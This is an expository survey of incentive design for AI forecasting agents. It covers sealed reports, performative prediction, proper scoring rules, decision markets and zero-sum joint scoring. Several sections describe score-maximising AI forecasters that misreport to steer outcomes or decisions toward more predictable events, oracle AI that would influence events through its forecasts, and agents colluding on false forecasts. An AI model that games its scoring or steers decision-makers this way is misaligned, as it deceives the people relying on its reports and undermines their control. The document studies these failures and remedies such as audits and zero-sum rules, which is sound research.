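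Discussion works less well when only one agent knows the decisive fact. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but other facts, each known to only one agent, showed that the other option was better. After a discussion, the majority chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials with Claude Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% with the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

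The models could therefore use the evidence, but the groups failed to pool it. This favours asking each agent for a sealed list of its findings and giving all the lists to one decision-maker, as long as the agents include facts that seem unimportant to them. A buyer that also wants agents to correct one another can let them discuss their findings afterwards and base the payments on the sealed reports. Agents would then gain nothing by copying, and the buyer could see which agents changed their answers. An agent with a stake in the decision can still try to sway the others during the discussion, so the buyer has to check any new claims against the sealed findings.

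## Forecasts that change what they forecast

When a credit agent publishes a high default risk for a firm, lenders may charge the firm higher interest, which can push it into default. This is performative prediction, where publishing or using a forecast changes the probability of what it forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also applies the term to cases where borrowers rearrange their finances to suit a credit-scoring model until the model stops working. A forecast can also make its own outcome less likely. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, notes that supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win may not bother to vote.

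A published default forecast changes the default risk itself, whereas a report under interdependent values changes only what others believe about a fixed fact, such as the quality of the dataset. A buyer who watches whether the firm defaults learns something about the risk after this forecast, but not about the risk after a different one. A payment that depends on the outcome can therefore fail to elicit a truthful forecast even if the forecaster cares only about that payment.

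### The response function and its fixed points

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes the effect with a response function f. If the forecaster publishes the probability r for an event, the event's probability becomes f(r). The forecaster knows f, but the buyer of the forecast does not. A forecast is a fixed point if f(r) = r, which means it is accurate once published. The paper uses being a fixed point as the standard of honesty, because the forecaster's belief about the event depends on what it publishes.

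Suppose a firm's default risk is f(r) = 0.24 + 0.4r, where r is the agent's forecast of that risk. The risk is 24% if the agent forecasts 0% and 64% if it forecasts 100%. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because the risk would then be 36%. The only accurate forecast is the fixed point, where f(r) = r, which is 0.24/0.6 = 0.4, or 40%.

A continuous response function always has at least one fixed point, and it has exactly one if the absolute value of its slope stays below some constant less than 1. A response function that jumps may have none. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of policy makers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid wave exceeds 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave and nothing else does, every possible forecast is wrong.

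There can also be several fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run, and readers consider this forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. With the response function used in the example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once published.

### Why a proper score rewards steering

If the forecaster receives the Brier score, its average score is

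1 − f(r)(1 − f(r)) − (r − f(r))²

The first subtracted term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The table shows both for the default example.

| Forecast | Resulting default risk | Loss from unpredictability | Loss from inaccuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (fixed point) | 0.40 | 0.2400 | 0 | 0.760 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.2304 | 0.0036 | 0.766 |
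| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.2176 | 0.0144 | 0.768 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.2016 | 0.0324 | 0.766 |

The best-scoring report is 0.2, half the fixed point and well below the 32% risk that follows it. When a forecast has no influence, the unpredictability term is constant, so the forecaster can only reduce its inaccuracy. Here it can also reduce unpredictability. Near the fixed point, moving the forecast by a small amount d adds inaccuracy in proportion to d² but changes unpredictability in proportion to d, so a small enough move in the right direction improves the score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this conflict between accuracy and the best score is typical. If a smooth response function is drawn at random, under mild conditions on the draw, the best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

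In the table, steering happens to help the firm. If the response were 0.36 + 0.4r instead, the fixed point would be 0.6 and the best report 0.8, which would raise the default risk from 60% to 68%. The forecaster would gain from this only because a default is easier to predict at 68% than at 60%. In the bank example, forecasting a run with certainty gets the highest Brier score, and a run then follows with a probability of 94.6%.

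This matters for oracle AI, a proposal to make very capable systems safer by letting them only forecast, not act. A system that published forecasts and maximised its score would still have a reason to influence events through those forecasts.

### How large the error gets

Let G(r) be the average score of a forecast r that is accurate. For two outcomes, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive on the error of the best report comes to

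|r − f(r)| ≤ |f′(r)| · |G′(r)| / G″(r)

The slope f′ is the forecaster's influence. G′ measures how much the score rewards a shift in the probability, and G″ measures how heavily it penalizes inaccuracy. For the Brier score, the ratio of G′ to G″ is the distance between the forecast and 50%. In the default example, the bound is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the gap between the report of 0.2 and the risk of 0.32.

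In simulations with two outcomes and linear responses, the largest errors matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5 and were smaller for steeper slopes, partly because a forecast can't go below 0 or above 1. Oesterheld and colleagues also drew random linear responses for forecasts over five outcomes. In the 948 runs that finished, the Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. These are toy models, and real responses may be much weaker or far from linear.

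If there are only two outcomes, a buyer who knows an upper limit on the slope can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. The rule uses an exponential function, G(r) = e^(Kr), for which the ratio in the bound is 1/K everywhere. With K = 40, the agent in the default example reports 41.7%, and the risk is 40.7%.

The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously across forecasts. With K = 40, a small error is penalized about 790 times as heavily near a forecast of 2/3 as near 1/2. A model trained on such a score might learn to forecast well only in the upper part of the range. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every rule with this guarantee, the variation in stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. The buyer also needs to know the limit on the slope, which can be hard to find. *Price as Focal Point* observes that donors and journalists respond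 to polls and debates as well as to market prices, so the separate effect of a price is difficult to measure.

With three or more outcomes, such as full repayment, restructuring and default, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecaster has only slight influence, the smallest error any rule can guarantee still grows at least in proportion to that influence.

### Audits and retraining

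Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit that is more likely to catch larger misreports. Suppose the expected penalty is c · (r − p)², where r is the report and p is the probability the event would have had without the forecast. In one of Chan's two models, the forecast moves the probability from p towards the forecast, so p is also the fixed point. The default example fits this model with p = 0.4. With the Brier score, the agent's best report rises from 0.2 to 0.367 when c = 1 and to 0.396 when c = 10, but no finite penalty brings it to 0.4. Chan proves that no finite penalty makes p the best report for any strictly proper scoring rule and any p strictly between 0 and 1 except 0.5.

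Chan proposes replacing the score with a fixed salary minus the audit penalty. The forecaster then has no reason to make the event more predictable, so it reports p. Whether p is the right target depends on how people respond to the forecast. In Chan's other model, a confident forecast pushes the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home. If the candidate would have had a 90% chance of winning, the salary rule rewards a forecast of 90%, which lowers that chance to 64%. The auditor also needs evidence about p, but Chan concedes that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that it is unclear how to impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

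Oesterheld and colleagues consider training methods that treat the event's probability as given while the model adjusts its forecast. For example, a developer could publish a forecast, retrain the model on what happens and publish the next one. In the default example, forecasts that start at 0 move to 24%, 33.6% and 37.4%, toward the fixed point of 40%. In the bank example, they settle at 10% if they start below 60% and at 90% if they start above it. The starting point, rather than the forecaster's score, then determines whether there is a panic. A prediction market in which every trader is small also ends up near a fixed point, because no trader can gain much by moving the price.

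Such training doesn't rule out steering. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a model may search for the forecast with the highest expected score, even if its training never rewarded influence on the outcome. Developers or competition may also favour whichever models score best in use.

### Forecasts that decide what to do

A buyer often wants a forecast to help choose an action. Suppose a bank can offer a struggling firm one of two rescue plans. The firm has a 50% chance of repaying under plan 1 and a 25% chance under plan 2. The bank asks a forecaster for both probabilities and picks the plan with the higher forecast. The forecasts affect which plan the bank carries out, though they don't change either probability. The bank can then check only the forecast for the plan it chose.

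If the forecaster is honest, the bank picks plan 1, and the Brier score averages 0.75. If the forecaster reports 20% for plan 1 and 25% for plan 2, the bank picks plan 2, and the score averages 0.8125. The forecast for plan 2 is accurate, and nobody tests the false forecast for plan 1.

The probabilities come from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm. They proved that if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both the best action and an honest forecast for it. Paying only for improvements on earlier forecasts doesn't help. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes a manager who uses a market to choose between two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%, while an expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%.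 The expert can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, which pays only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore reports a falsely low chance for B so that the manager will hire A.

The result doesn't cover rules that favour good outcomes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) suggests offering one expert a share of the profit and asking for a recommendation. If the bank pays 1 when the firm repays and 0 otherwise, the forecaster wants plan 1 but has no reason to state the probability correctly. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small proper score can give it a reason. With 0.2 times the Brier score added, the forecaster gets 0.65 on average for honesty and 0.41 for steering the bank to plan 2. The weight must be smaller than the difference in value between the plans, here 0.25. The decision maker must also put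 a value on every outcome, which is harder when more than money is at stake.

### Choosing every action some of the time

Chen and colleagues' other remedy keeps an ordinary scoring rule but makes the choice partly random, so that every action has some chance of being taken. The decision maker then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the action it took. Suppose the bank picks the better-looking plan with a probability of 90% and the other with 10%. It multiplies the score by 1/0.9 if it picks the better-looking plan and by 10 if it picks the other. These factors cancel the probabilities in the average score, so an honest forecaster averages 0.75 + 0.8125 = 1.5625 whichever plan looks better. Reporting 20% for plan 1 lowers this average by 0.3² = 0.09, with no offsetting gain.

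They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If every question has some chance of being graded, and the assistant weights the graded question by the inverse of that chance, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

The drawback is that the decision maker must sometimes take an action it knows to be worse. The bank picks plan 2 a tenth of the time, which lowers the average chance of repayment from 50% to 47.5%. Chen and colleagues prove that a market can't avoid this, because experts have no reason to be accurate about an action that has no chance of being chosen. Reducing the chance of choosing a worse action makes such choices rarer but payments larger. At a chance of 1 in 1,000, the bank would have to multiply the score by 1,000, and a decision market's worst-case loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. Experts may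 also doubt that the decision maker would ever take a disastrous action, which would remove their incentive to be accurate about it.

### Forecasters that compete

Hudson's joint scoring rules let the decision maker always take the best action. At least two forecasters report on every action, and each receives

own score − average score of the others

where the scores come from a symmetric proper scoring rule. An easily predicted action raises everyone's score equally, so the gain from steering cancels. If two forecasters both lead the bank to plan 2 and both forecast 25% for it, each earns 0.8125 − 0.8125 = 0, the same as when both are honest about plan 1.

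The decision maker also needs a suitable way to combine the reports. In Hudson's main version, it acts on the most favourable forecast for each action. Suppose forecaster 2 is honest and forecaster 1 reports 20% for plan 1. The bank still picks plan 1 because forecaster 2 gives it 50%, so forecaster 1 loses 0.09 to forecaster 2. If forecaster 1 instead exaggerates plan 2 to 60%, the bank picks plan 2, and forecaster 1 loses 0.35², or about 0.12. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes its preferred action and gets an honest forecast for it. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones achieve this. Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong, although if an error is large enough, a rival can profit by getting the decision maker to take the misjudged action.

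The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. If one is better informed, it gains most when the chosen action is the one on which its rival is most mistaken. Suppose the true chances of repayment are 50% under plan 1 and 40% under plan 2. Forecaster 1 knows this, while forecaster 2 believes and reports 30% and 10%. If forecaster 1 is honest, the bank picks plan 1, and forecaster 1 gains 0.2² = 0.04. If forecaster 1 lowers its forecast for plan 1 to 30%, the bank picks plan 2, and forecaster 1 gains 0.3² = 0.09. Private information therefore gives forecaster 1 a motive to steer the bank's choice again. Hudson names unequal information as the main theoretical question for further work.

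Collusion harms the incentives less than in peer prediction, where agents could raise their joint payment by agreeing on a lie. Here the payments add up to zero, so the forecasters as a group can't earn more by lying. Two forecasters who collude against an honest third earn the average of their own scores minus the third's score, so they can't profit from an easier action either. Joint action helps in one variant, where the decision maker averages the forecasts. With three or more forecasters, a single honest one may be unable to change the decision, but all except one acting together can expose a false forecast and profit from it.

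However, the forecasters also lose nothing by lying together. If both report 20% for plan 1 and 25% for plan 2, the bank picks plan 2, the worse plan, and each forecaster earns 0. Either could earn 0.09 by reporting 50% for plan 1 instead. That incentive protects the bank from joint lies by rivals, but not by two agents controlled by a firm that prefers plan 2.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training let models learn how their forecasts affected the choice of action. With an ordinary score, the models became more accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Models trained on the zero-sum score kept improving on both measures. Zero-sum training also reduced steering that models had already learned. It worked fastest when the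 two forecasts came from slightly different versions of a model, which suggests that small disagreements need not be harmful.

### Forecasts with a condition attached

Forecasts for separate plans avoid one problem of the default example, because publishing them doesn't change the probabilities they describe. Boeken and colleagues generalise this by asking for a forecast conditional on whatever carries the forecast's influence to the outcome. If a credit forecast affects a firm only through its interest rate, the agent would state the default risk at a rate of 6% and at 12%. Lenders can use both numbers to set the rate without making either wrong. In the Covid example, where no single forecast could be right, the correct answer is a large wave without distancing and no wave with it.

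The condition has to block every path from the forecast to the outcome. If customers also leave when they read that the firm is in trouble, conditioning on the interest rate alone is not enough. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every path. Hudson gives the similar example of a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant. The forecaster can still influence which dish the professor orders, for example by predicting a disappointing meal so that the professor picks something cheap.

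Even when a correct forecast exists, an incorrect one can earn the agent a higher score. Suppose a firm's default risk is 40% at an interest rate of 6% and 80% at a rate of 12%, and lenders charge 12% if the forecast for the lower rate is above 50%. An honest agent averages a Brier score of 0.76, where higher is better. If it instead reports 60% for the lower rate, lenders charge 12%, its accurate forecast of 80% for that rate averages 0.84, and the firm's default risk doubles. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, even if every condition always has some chance of occurring. Chen and colleagues' method would work, but only if the buyer knew how likely lenders were to choose each rate.

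Their own remedy is to charge the forecaster for inaccuracy alone. With a single event, the buyer can't separate inaccuracy from unpredictability. With n similar firms that receive the same forecast r, it can use the share m that default and charge

(m − r)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

The second term removes the part of the squared error due to chance. If the forecast is 0.2 and the resulting risk is 0.32, the charge averages 0.12² = 0.0144 for any group of at least two firms whose defaults are independent. The charge for an accurate forecast averages zero, however unpredictable the defaults are. In the original default example, the best report is therefore the fixed point of 0.4.

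For conditional forecasts, the buyer needs at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs. A forecast for an interest rate that no lender ever charges is never tested. Boeken and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be hard to show that a condition blocks every path. If several forecasts would be accurate, the charge gives the forecaster no reason to choose the least harmful one. If the newspaper example had a group of similar banks instead of one, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all incur no charge.
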